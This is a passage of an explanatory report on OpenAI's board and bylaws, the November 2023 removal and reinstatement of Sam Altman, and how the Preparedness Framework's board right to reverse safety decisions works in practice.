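# OpenAI's board, its right to reverse safety decisions, and the removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

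## OpenAI's board before the crisis and Altman's assurance that it could fire him

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole enterprise, including the commercial arm that sold the products, and Altman was chief executive and a board member. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person, benefits all of humanity. Altman had said publicly that the technology could go badly wrong, so it was fair to ask who could overrule him.

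On 22 June 2023 Sam Altman told a conference audience that the board could fire him, and on 17 November it fired him. By 22 November, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, he was chief executive again and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. On 18 December OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on models that could cause catastrophic harm. The policy says that the chief executive decides what to do about such a model and that the board can reverse his decision.

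The reversal right therefore did not exist during the crisis. In November the directors used a different and much older power, the power to dismiss, so any lesson about the reversal right from those five days has to be inferred from their use of that power.

### Who controlled what in 2023

OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt charity incorporated in Delaware, was at the top of OpenAI's chain of control, according to the legal scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. Throughout this report, "the board" means the directors of this charity. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation in a restructuring in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

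The charity was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their stakes. (In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners put in money.) OpenAI GP LLC also managed another company, OpenAI LLC, in which the partnership held the majority and Microsoft 49 percent. The board's control came from holding the managing position at each level and did not depend on owning most of the equity. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the charity's own interest in OpenAI LLC was 50 percent or less.

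Investors and staff accepted a cap on their returns, which is why the partnership was called a "capped-profit company", and anything above the cap was to go to the charity. The operating agreement warned that the company might never make a profit and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". By the autumn of 2023 the company was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

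OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, describes the company's "primary fiduciary duty" as a duty to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Aprill and colleagues say more narrowly that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, in light of its charitable purposes. On either wording, the directors had no obligation to earn shareholders a return, and shareholders could not vote them out. During the crisis, Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had no seat on the board. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had no say either. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board could essentially decide things unilaterally. Investors could still exert influence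 without a vote. Brenner said they had "a lot to say because they provide the capital", and Confino noted that Microsoft could withhold the computing resources on which OpenAI's technology ran.

### How a majority could remove a director

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders to elect and dismiss its directors. Its bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016 and are included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, gave that power to the corporation's "members", who were the directors themselves. The members could remove any director at any time, with or without cause. They could do so in writing, without a meeting, a vote or prior notice, if enough of them signed to have carried the motion at a meeting with every member present and voting. A majority of the directors could therefore remove a colleague without telling them first.

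The board could dismiss an officer of the corporation, such as its chief executive, with or without cause, but only at a meeting or by the written consent of every director. A meeting required at least forty-eight hours' notice to every director if notice went out by telephone or electronically. A chief executive who sat on the board would therefore either know of the meeting in advance or have to consent in writing to his own dismissal.

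However, a majority could use the two rules together. It could first remove the chief executive from the board in writing, along with any director likely to side with him. The remaining directors would then be the whole board, and could immediately dismiss him as an officer by unanimous written consent. This is an interpretation of what the 2016 text allowed, not evidence of the paperwork the directors used on 17 November 2023.

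It is also uncertain how much of the 2016 bylaws still applied in 2023. They capped the board at seven directors, but it had nine at the start of 2023. They also made the president the chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. The members could amend the bylaws and probably had. Later, second-hand evidence does support the threshold for firing the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade-news item on court documents, reports that the Columbia law professor David Schizer found that a simple majority of the nonprofit board was enough before October 2025.

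So how many votes was that? Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, lists the directors named in OpenAI's tax filing for 2021. Leaving out Holden Karnofsky, who departed that year, nine remain. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other six were:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre
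- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn
- Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink
- Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas

Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023, and Hurd left in July after entering the presidential race, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023).

| Period in 2023 | Directors | Votes for a majority | Directors other than Altman and Brockman |
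|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left (March) | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| After Hurd left (July) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The four directors who removed Altman in November (D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner) would have been one vote short on the board of nine and would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them. On the board of six they were a majority by themselves, but all four had to agree. Altman and Brockman were presumably opposed, so losing one vote would have left the board split three to three, short of a majority.

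The number of votes needed for a majority fell only in March. Hurd's exit did not change it, because four is a majority of both seven and six. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) claims that Hoffman might have been able to stop the removal had he stayed. His vote alone could not have done so, because the four directors who removed Altman would still have been a majority of seven. The claim has to rest on his standing with the others, and Semafor does refer to his stature. Semafor's unnamed sources also said that Altman himself had insisted on Hoffman's departure, because of a conflict of interest with Hoffman's own AI company, and had spent recent months trying to add directors.

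### The assurance of June 2023

Altman made his remark at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco, when OpenAI's board had seven directors. He had spent much of the spring travelling the world to talk to governments about AI, and the month before the summit he had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Analytics India Magazine, his interviewer, Emily Chang of Bloomberg, said he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him.

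Altman said they shouldn't. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a collection of quotations from the event, has the fullest wording of his answer. He said that no one person should be trusted and that he had no super-voting shares, which some technology founders use to keep control of companies they no longer mostly own. He added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important," which people would quote back at him in November. He ended by saying that the governance of the technology belonged to humanity as a whole. In the Analytics India Magazine version, he also said that the board itself would need, over time, to be "democratised to include all of humanity". Bloomberg News also reported on the interview, in an article republished by Government Technology as *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*, but left this exchange out.

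Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis that Altman had frequently mentioned the board's power to fire him. He also liked to point out that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported from the same summit that he had initially forgone a stake so that a majority of the board would stay independent of the company. "Independent" here meant holding no shares, so even a director who ran OpenAI day to day could count as independent, as Altman apparently did.

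According to WIRED's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Altman presented the nonprofit structure as a safeguard. The directors could keep him in check whatever he did with Microsoft's billions, and could fire him if they came to think he was acting dangerously or against humanity's interests. People therefore had to trust only the arrangement around Altman, not Altman himself. This was a reasonable assurance, and better than asking for personal trust, but it assumed that the directors would learn in time that something was wrong and that a dismissal would hold.

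Altman returned to the subject in January 2024, in an interview with Brad Stone of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) reports that when he was reminded of what he had said about the board's power to fire him, he answered that "the board did that". He said that he had been confused and caught off guard, but that this was the structure, and he had begun to think about what to do next. He said he considered coming back only when some board members called him the following morning. "The board did have all of the power there," he said. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, interrupted to say that pressure from employees had led to the decision to bring him back.

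Her interruption fits awkwardly with his account. Altman was right that the directors had the legal power to fire him and used it. If they had all of the power, though, it is hard to see why staff pressure settled the matter within five days. In June, Altman had pointed to the board when asked about accountability. At Davos in January, he also said that the body overseeing him needed "some accountability too", and called this a clear issue with what had happened.

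### Being informed, reversing a decision, removing the chief executive

A board may have the power to find out what its chief executive is doing, to reverse a particular decision of his, and to remove him. Altman's assurance was about the power to remove him, while the December 2023 framework is about reversing decisions. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made some provision for all three powers, but on very different terms.

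Every director could examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, a right most useful to a director who already suspected something. The bylaws did not explicitly require the chief executive to tell the board about a product launch or a safety test. They did include a protection, suited to a board with honest officers, for directors who relied in good faith on what the officers told them.

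The chief executive ran the business "subject to control of the Board", so the directors could legally have overruled Altman on almost anything well before December 2023. The framework put that power in writing for safety decisions in particular. Under the 2016 rules, overruling him would have required an act of the board, which meant either two days' notice to Altman or his signature. A little oddly, four of the six directors could remove a colleague from the board without telling him, but they could not overrule him without his knowledge while he was still a director.

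Removing a chief executive leaves his decisions in place until somebody revisits them, so it is a clumsy remedy for one bad decision. It is a better remedy when the directors no longer believe him. Both removing him and reversing his decisions depend on information, since directors cannot overturn a decision they have not heard about. The board's public explanation on 17 November for dismissing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" and that this hindered it in doing its job.

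### Musk v. OpenAI as a source

For more than two years the public had to judge that account mostly from anonymous briefings and a few statements. Much of the sworn evidence comes from Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, claimed that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission in favour of profit. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and up to $180 billion moved from the for-profit arm to the nonprofit, the Observer reported on 12 May 2026, when closing arguments were due later that week. Because the case was about OpenAI's founding purpose and its money, a verdict for either side would not settle whether the directors had good reason to act in November 2023, or whether a board like theirs can restrain a chief executive.

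The testimony is still useful because witnesses spoke under oath, the opposing side could cross-examine them, and several had been in meetings or on calls during the crisis. A director's sworn account of his own reasons is much better evidence than an unnamed source's guess. Sutskever, for example, testified that in the year before the removal he had begun compiling evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty.

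Lawyers for the two sides chose the questions to win a case about something else, and the witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years earlier. Many of them also had a great deal of money at stake. Sutskever put his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion, and Brockman put his at about $30 billion. Sutskever had also founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, so his interests conflicted. Schizer, the authority on the voting threshold, was Musk's own expert witness. Testimony deserves most weight where it matches a document from the time or goes against the witness's interests. Sutskever's acknowledgement that the removal "seemed rushed" went against his interests because he had helped to carry it out.

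## The removal and return of Sam Altman, 17 to 22 November 2023

Between Friday 17 November and Wednesday 22 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, appointed two successive interim chief executives and then agreed to take him back. They had legal control of the company throughout. Nobody outside the board could vote to overrule them, so the crisis could end only on terms they accepted.

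| Date (2023) | What happened | Directors with formal control |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 Nov | The board dismisses Altman, removes him and Brockman as directors, and makes Mira Murati interim chief executive | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| Sat 18 and Sun 19 Nov | Talks on Altman's return fail. The directors discuss a merger with the rival company Anthropic, then replace Murati with Emmett Shear | The same four |
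| Mon 20 Nov | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly all OpenAI's staff threaten to leave, and Sutskever joins them | The same four, now divided three to one |
| Tue 21 and Wed 22 Nov | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return | The same four, until the new directors take their seats |
| Wed 29 Nov | OpenAI confirms Altman's return and the new board | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor |

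### Friday: the dismissal

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November and asked to talk at noon the next day. Brockman described what followed in a post on the social network X, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed in full. Altman joined a video call at noon and found the whole board there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would be out very soon.

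At 12:19 pm Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and four minutes later he sent the link. Brockman, the board's chairman, then learned that the other directors had fired Altman. They had also removed Brockman from the board, but considered him "vital to the company" and wanted him to stay on as president. OpenAI published its announcement around the same time. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had heard the news one minute before the public did.

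Brockman wrote that, as far as he knew, the only member of the management team who had known in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had found out the night before. But Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had talked with Murati "for a long time" about possibly removing Altman, according to Mint, citing Reuters. Both accounts can be true if Murati had long known about the idea and learned only on Thursday that it was about to happen.

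The board did not publish the vote count. It had six directors that morning and a majority needed four, so D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner must all have been in favour unless Altman or Brockman voted for his own removal. In a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession, because most of the board had been too friendly with Altman before then.

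Altman had less than a day's notice of the call and Brockman had none. If the 48-hour notice rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four directors probably acted by written consent, first removing Altman and Brockman from the board and then removing Altman as chief executive.

### The public statement and the first resignations

OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal under the headline "OpenAI announces leadership transition". The board said that, after "a deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. It said it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company.

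The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misdescribed and did not mention a dispute over safety, money or any particular product. They explained their reasons more fully only later. They described their actions mildly, writing that Altman would "depart" and that Brockman would be "stepping down" as chairman. They did not say outright that Brockman had lost his board seat, but they left him off their list of the remaining directors.

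Murati immediately became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. She had been on OpenAI's leadership team for five years and already ran its research, product and safety work. The directors said they had "the utmost confidence" in her and expected a seamless transition.

Brockman resigned within hours, as Giles (2023) reported that evening in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*. Three senior researchers followed him the same day: Szymon Sidor, Aleksander Mądry and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported their departures in an update, crediting The Information, a technology news site. Altman posted that the day had been a little like reading his own eulogy while still alive.

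In a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, McCauley said that after the removal, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is good evidence of what the directors believed at the time but weaker evidence of what Altman and Brockman said.

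### The weekend: talks about Altman's return

By Saturday 18 November the directors were discussing whether to reverse Altman's removal, which they had announced the day before. They reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but then let a deadline pass without doing so. OpenAI's executives took part in the talks and pressed the board to resign. In a letter to the board on 20 November, quoted at length in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, employees wrote that the leadership team had worked with the directors "around the clock" and had suggested that the most stabilising course was for the directors to resign in favour of a qualified board. The employees also accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith.

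In a deposition two years later, Sutskever said that during these talks the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and he remembered her putting it even more bluntly. The employees' letter, written within days of the meeting, attributed almost the same remark to the board as a whole. Both accounts come from people who by then wanted Altman back. The remark was more reasonable than it may sound, because the directors owed their duties to a charity with a public purpose, and a charity's purpose can in principle outlive a company it controls. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

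While he was out of office, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a "directionally good or bad" way, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became an exhibit at the trial (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

On Sunday 19 November Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters and posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge. According to OODA Loop, the board had by then seemed open to his return, after complaints from investors including Microsoft. But that night the directors told staff that he would not return.

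### The approach to Anthropic

Over the same weekend, the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, one of its main competitors and the developer of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in 2021 to start the company with several colleagues.

Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He thought it had come up on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, and said that Toner had told the other directors about it on a board call. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. The Anthropic side expressed excitement but raised practical difficulties, though Sutskever did not know what they were. The discussions ended almost immediately.

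Sutskever said that he had been "very unhappy" about the idea because he did not want OpenAI and Anthropic to merge. He recalled that the other directors had been "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. After the deposition was released, Toner publicly denied this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. She said that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disagreed that the directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger.

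Sutskever's and Toner's accounts contradict each other less than this suggests. Marketing AI Institute reported that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The two accounts do conflict on whether the other directors were in favour. Only Sutskever was under oath, but he was recalling a brief conversation from two years earlier and hedged several of his answers, and Toner knew her own position better than he did. They agree that a call between the board and Anthropic took place. The Observer reported that at the trial in May 2026 Sutskever again confirmed the talks and said, more mildly, that he had been "not excited" by the idea.

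### Emmett Shear replaces Murati

With Altman's return ruled out for the moment, the board named Emmett Shear, who had run the live-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. The directors had reportedly also approached Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, but both declined. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) dated the announcement to Monday 20 November, though the board made the decision on Sunday night in San Francisco.

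Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday morning. The board was still using its ordinary legal powers and needed nobody's approval to appoint him. But the directors had declared their utmost confidence in Murati two days before they replaced her, and she had reportedly been planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. Employees complained in their letter that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company".

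### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded within hours by announcing on X that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft, where Altman would lead a new AI research group. The Information (2023) reported this at 12:17 am Pacific time on Monday 20 November, about six and a half hours before it reported the staff letter at 6:49 am. Employees therefore already had somewhere to go when news of their threat broke, and they mentioned Microsoft's offer in the letter.

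Employees told the directors that the board was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They said that they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that Microsoft had assured them of a position for every OpenAI employee. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced their conditions for staying. The board had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all the current directors had to resign. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the business software company Salesforce. Hurd, a former congressman, had left OpenAI's board in July. If the board refused, the signatories would leave "imminently".

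The number of signatures grew through the day, which is why sources disagree about it:

- More than 500 of 770 employees had signed when the Wall Street Journal reported on the letter on Monday 20 November, according to PYMNTS.
- By 5:10 pm Eastern time that day the count was 738 of about 770, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.
- By the end of Monday it was 747 of 770, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

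The often-repeated figure of 745 falls between the last two counts. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave a lower figure, "at least 725", on 21 November, probably from an earlier count despite the later date. All these figures are for people who threatened to leave. Dozens of employees reportedly announced their resignations when the board appointed Shear.

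Sutskever was one of the signatories. Three days after telling Altman that he was fired, he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and said he would do everything he could to reunite the company. The employees wanted every current director to resign, so he was also demanding his own resignation. He testified in 2026 that signing had been a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, and that he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed. According to the Observer, he also said that he had avoided the internet during the crisis and had been largely unaware of developments such as Microsoft's plan to hire Altman. This seems slightly inconsistent with his signing a letter in which his colleagues discussed that plan, unless he learned of it from the letter.

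After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still opposed Altman's return. As three of the four directors, they had a majority and full legal control. Sutskever would have needed two of them to join him to reinstate Altman by a board vote. By Monday night, none of them had publicly changed position.

### The settlement

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the East Coast, that it had "reached an agreement in principle for Sam to return to OpenAI as CEO" (404 Media, *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*). Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported Altman's formal reinstatement on Wednesday 29 November, when OpenAI published messages from him and from Taylor, the board's new chairman.

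The terms covered the company's management, its board and an inquiry into what had happened. Altman became chief executive again, replacing Shear, who had held the post for a few days. Murati returned as chief technology officer and Brockman as president. Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry had already rejoined, and Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

The new board had three members: Taylor, who became chair; Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, though Sutskever remained an employee for the time being. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman did not return to the board until March 2024. Microsoft, which had never had a seat, gained a non-voting observer at board meetings.

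Employees got most of what they had asked for, but not all of it:

| What employees demanded on 20 November | What the settlement provided |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined, but Hurd did not |
| Altman reinstated | Chief executive again, but no longer a director |
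| Brockman reinstated | President again, but no longer a director or chairman |

Accounts describe the directors' departure differently. The Mendocino Voice wrote that McCauley resigned, while Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that she and Toner "were themselves ousted". Resignation is closer to the legal position, since only the directors could remove a director and the holdouts were a majority, though "ousted" fairly describes the pressure on them. In his message in the joint announcement he and Taylor made to staff on 29 November, Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for "working with us" to reach the solution and credited Shear with a "key and constructive role" in it.

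The agreement did not make Altman formally harder to dismiss. Before the crisis, he and Brockman had two of the board's six votes, so the other four directors had to be unanimous to remove him. Afterwards he had no vote, and two of the three directors could dismiss him. They also no longer had to remove him from the board, or give him notice of a board meeting, before dismissing him.

The settlement also provided for a review, which was not among the employees' conditions. Altman wrote on 29 November that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review of recent events. The board then set up a committee of only Taylor and Summers, so D'Angelo, who had voted for the removal, did not help supervise the review of it. Taylor announced on 8 December that the committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

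Neither Taylor nor Summers had been on the board that dismissed Altman, but both had been involved in the crisis. In the message announcing his return, Altman thanked them, along with Hurd and the Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, for putting "their lives on hold" to help. When questioned by OpenAI's lawyer in his deposition, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. WilmerHale completed its review in March 2024.

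## The right to reverse safety decisions and how it works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is mostly about how to measure dangerous capabilities in AI models. Only a few pages near the end set out the rules on who decides what to do about them.

The framework put the board's existing power to overrule Altman in writing and required the company to keep the board informed without waiting for a request. The duty to inform was arguably the more useful addition. OpenAI dropped most of it from the text in April 2025, but the reversal right is still there.

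### The decisions it applies to

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined in 2023 as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The first version covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act autonomously. For each, staff were to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safety measures.

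OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safety measures in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. Applying these limits takes judgment, because someone has to decide which rating a model deserves and whether the safety measures work. A chief executive could permit a launch without breaking any rule by accepting a "medium" rating that his own testers doubt. Ratings therefore go through the same decision procedure as everything else in the framework, including changes to the framework itself.

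### From the monthly report to the board

The procedure of December 2023 had five steps:

1. The Preparedness team, the staff who tested models for these dangers, wrote a monthly report with the latest ratings, forecasts and possible protective measures. It sent the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), to OpenAI Leadership and to the board.
2. The SAG, an internal group with members from across the company, assessed any case for action, such as a higher rating for a new model. Its chair made any final decision that the group needed.
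3. The chair forwarded the case to OpenAI Leadership with a draft of the next steps and the reasons for them. He or she also shared it with the board.
4. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person he designates, made the final decision and oversaw any safety measures.
5. The board could review the decision and require reports and information from Leadership. "Where necessary", it "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

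If Leadership approves a launch, the board can cancel it, order more testing, or restrict the model to trusted customers. The wording doesn't limit the board to making OpenAI more cautious, so a board that thought Leadership was being too timid could also order a release, as long as the limits on risk allowed it.

In an emergency, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to handle a report urgently, and the SAG's chair was to coordinate an immediate response with Leadership. The rule for emergencies does not mention the board. The directors would presumably still have received the case under the ordinary rules, but perhaps only after Leadership had acted.

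The directors who dismissed Altman had complained that he was not consistently candid with them. The new procedure was an improvement because directors who doubted management would have other sources of information. The people who did the testing were to send the board a monthly report, which did not have to pass through Altman. OpenAI also promised the board "appropriate documentation (i.e., without needing to proactively ask)", and the board could request an independent outside audit of the test results.

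This flow of information could shrink in two ways. The SAG's chair, Leadership or the board could change how often the monthly report came out, so the chief executive could make it less frequent. OpenAI also allowed redactions in the reports and decisions that it made visible "to the BoD and within OpenAI", because it kept some research compartmentalised. It is unclear whether the redactions applied only to what employees saw or also to what directors saw.

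Public descriptions at the time made the board's access sound a little more indirect. Mądry, who led the Preparedness team and had briefly resigned when the board dismissed Altman, told Bloomberg News, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore, that his team would send its monthly report to the SAG, which would analyse the work and send recommendations to Altman and the board. In OpenAI's own summary, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the SAG likewise reviews all reports and sends them "concurrently" to Leadership and the board.

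In both the summary and the framework, the directors would see the evidence only after the SAG had reviewed it. The framework is better for them because it sends them the monthly report directly. But the word "concurrently" appears only in the summary. Under the framework, the SAG's chair must share each case with the board, but there is no rule about when.

### What the chief executive controls

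Leadership is the "default decision-maker on all decisions", so a decision stands unless the board reverses it. Altman does not have to persuade the directors that a decision is right. To reverse it, they have to notice it, agree that it is wrong, and act.

He also chooses his own advisers. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair, and in the 2023 version it was to consult the board first. Membership rotates every year, though Leadership may reappoint people, so a member whose advice is unwelcome can lose the seat at the end of the year without being dismissed. The choice of chair matters most because the chair decides any question the group cannot settle.

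Even a unanimous SAG cannot delay a decision. OpenAI wrote that Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the discussion. The rule makes sense in an emergency, when the chief executive may need to withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a committee. But it also applies outside emergencies and to decisions that increase risk, so the chief executive can approve a launch before the SAG has finished its work, or without asking it.

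OpenAI also told the SAG to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and described a pause as a last resort. A recommendation to stop a launch should therefore be rare. If the directors see one, they have reason to take it seriously, particularly when the chief executive appointed the people who made it.

The same procedure governs amendments to the framework. The SAG considers a proposed change, Leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. So the chief executive decides on changes to the rules for how the board can overrule him, and his decision stands unless the board reverses it. To use that power, the directors would have to follow changes to the framework's text as well as the models.

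This arrangement is normal for a company, where full-time executives make decisions and part-time directors supervise them. A board that had to approve every safety measure would probably end up approving them without much thought. But OpenAI had claimed that its board provided more oversight than that. Altman said in June 2023 that nobody had to trust him personally, yet the framework leaves a great deal up to him.

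### What the rules leave out

Under the framework, Leadership's decisions take effect and the board may then reverse them. Much of the early coverage made this power sound stronger than it is. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) described it accurately, but SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) called it "veto power", which normally means the power to stop a decision from taking effect.

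Under a right of reversal, a launch goes ahead if the board is too divided, badly informed or slow to stop it. The same board would block the launch if its approval were required. Anything that makes it harder for the directors to act together therefore helps the chief executive.

Leadership does not have to give the directors even a day's warning before a release, or suspend a decision while they review it. The board has no deadline, which helps the directors somewhat, since they can reverse a decision weeks or months after Leadership made it.

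The framework has no voting rule, so the board's general rules presumably apply, including 48 hours' notice of meetings if the 2016 bylaws were still in force. A majority vote at a meeting would probably be enough. In December 2023 that meant two of the three directors, fewer than it had taken to remove Altman a month earlier.

Neither version of the framework requires a chief executive who is also a director to leave the room or abstain when the board considers reversing his decision. This made no practical difference in December 2023, because Altman had no board seat, but he regained one in March 2024. His single vote would rarely decide the outcome. His seat would have more effect on how quickly the board could act, because under the 2016 rules the directors could not act by written consent without his signature.

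OpenAI did not define "where necessary" either. The phrase most naturally means that the board itself decides when a reversal is necessary, so this gap, unlike most of the others, favours the directors.

### A launch against the SAG's advice

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concludes on a Monday morning that a new model's cyberattack safeguards are too weak, and advises against releasing it. At noon, Leadership disagrees and approves the launch for Tuesday morning. Leadership has broken no procedural rule, since the SAG only advises. If Leadership rates the remaining risk "medium", it has also stayed within the risk limit for releases.

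Under the 2023 procedure, the directors should have the SAG's case, because the chair has to share it with them. If they read it at once and call a meeting with 48 hours' notice as soon as they hear of the approval, they cannot meet before noon on Wednesday, more than a day after the release. They could act sooner if every director agreed to, including Altman if he is on the board. They could also gain a few hours by calling the meeting when the SAG's advice arrives, before they know what Leadership will decide.

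In practice, the chair of the board would probably phone Altman and ask him to wait, and Altman would probably agree, because an open fight with the board over a safety warning would be embarrassing. But the launch would then be delayed only because he agreed to it, since the written rules would not have stopped it.

If the board manages to reverse a decision before the release, OpenAI postpones the launch and annoys some customers. Reversing it after the release is much harder. The directors can order the company to withdraw the model or restrict access to it, but people may have already used it to do damage, and businesses may depend on it. If OpenAI has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so the company can no longer withdraw it.

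The right to reverse decisions is an awkward fit for the dangers the framework covers. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if its harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other criteria. Reversing a decision after release may come too late to help much with such harms. The right is more useful before release, or earlier, while OpenAI is still training the model.

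The board has since gained a way to give itself more time. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would become an independent board committee. According to The Decoder, the SSC can delay a release until OpenAI has addressed its safety concerns. In the example, if the committee hears of the dispute on Monday, it could hold the launch for the two days the full board needs, which would close most of the gap in timing. Oddly, OpenAI did not include this power in version 2 of the framework, published seven months later.

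OpenAI's own examples do not deal with a dispute of this kind. The first version ends with two scenarios:

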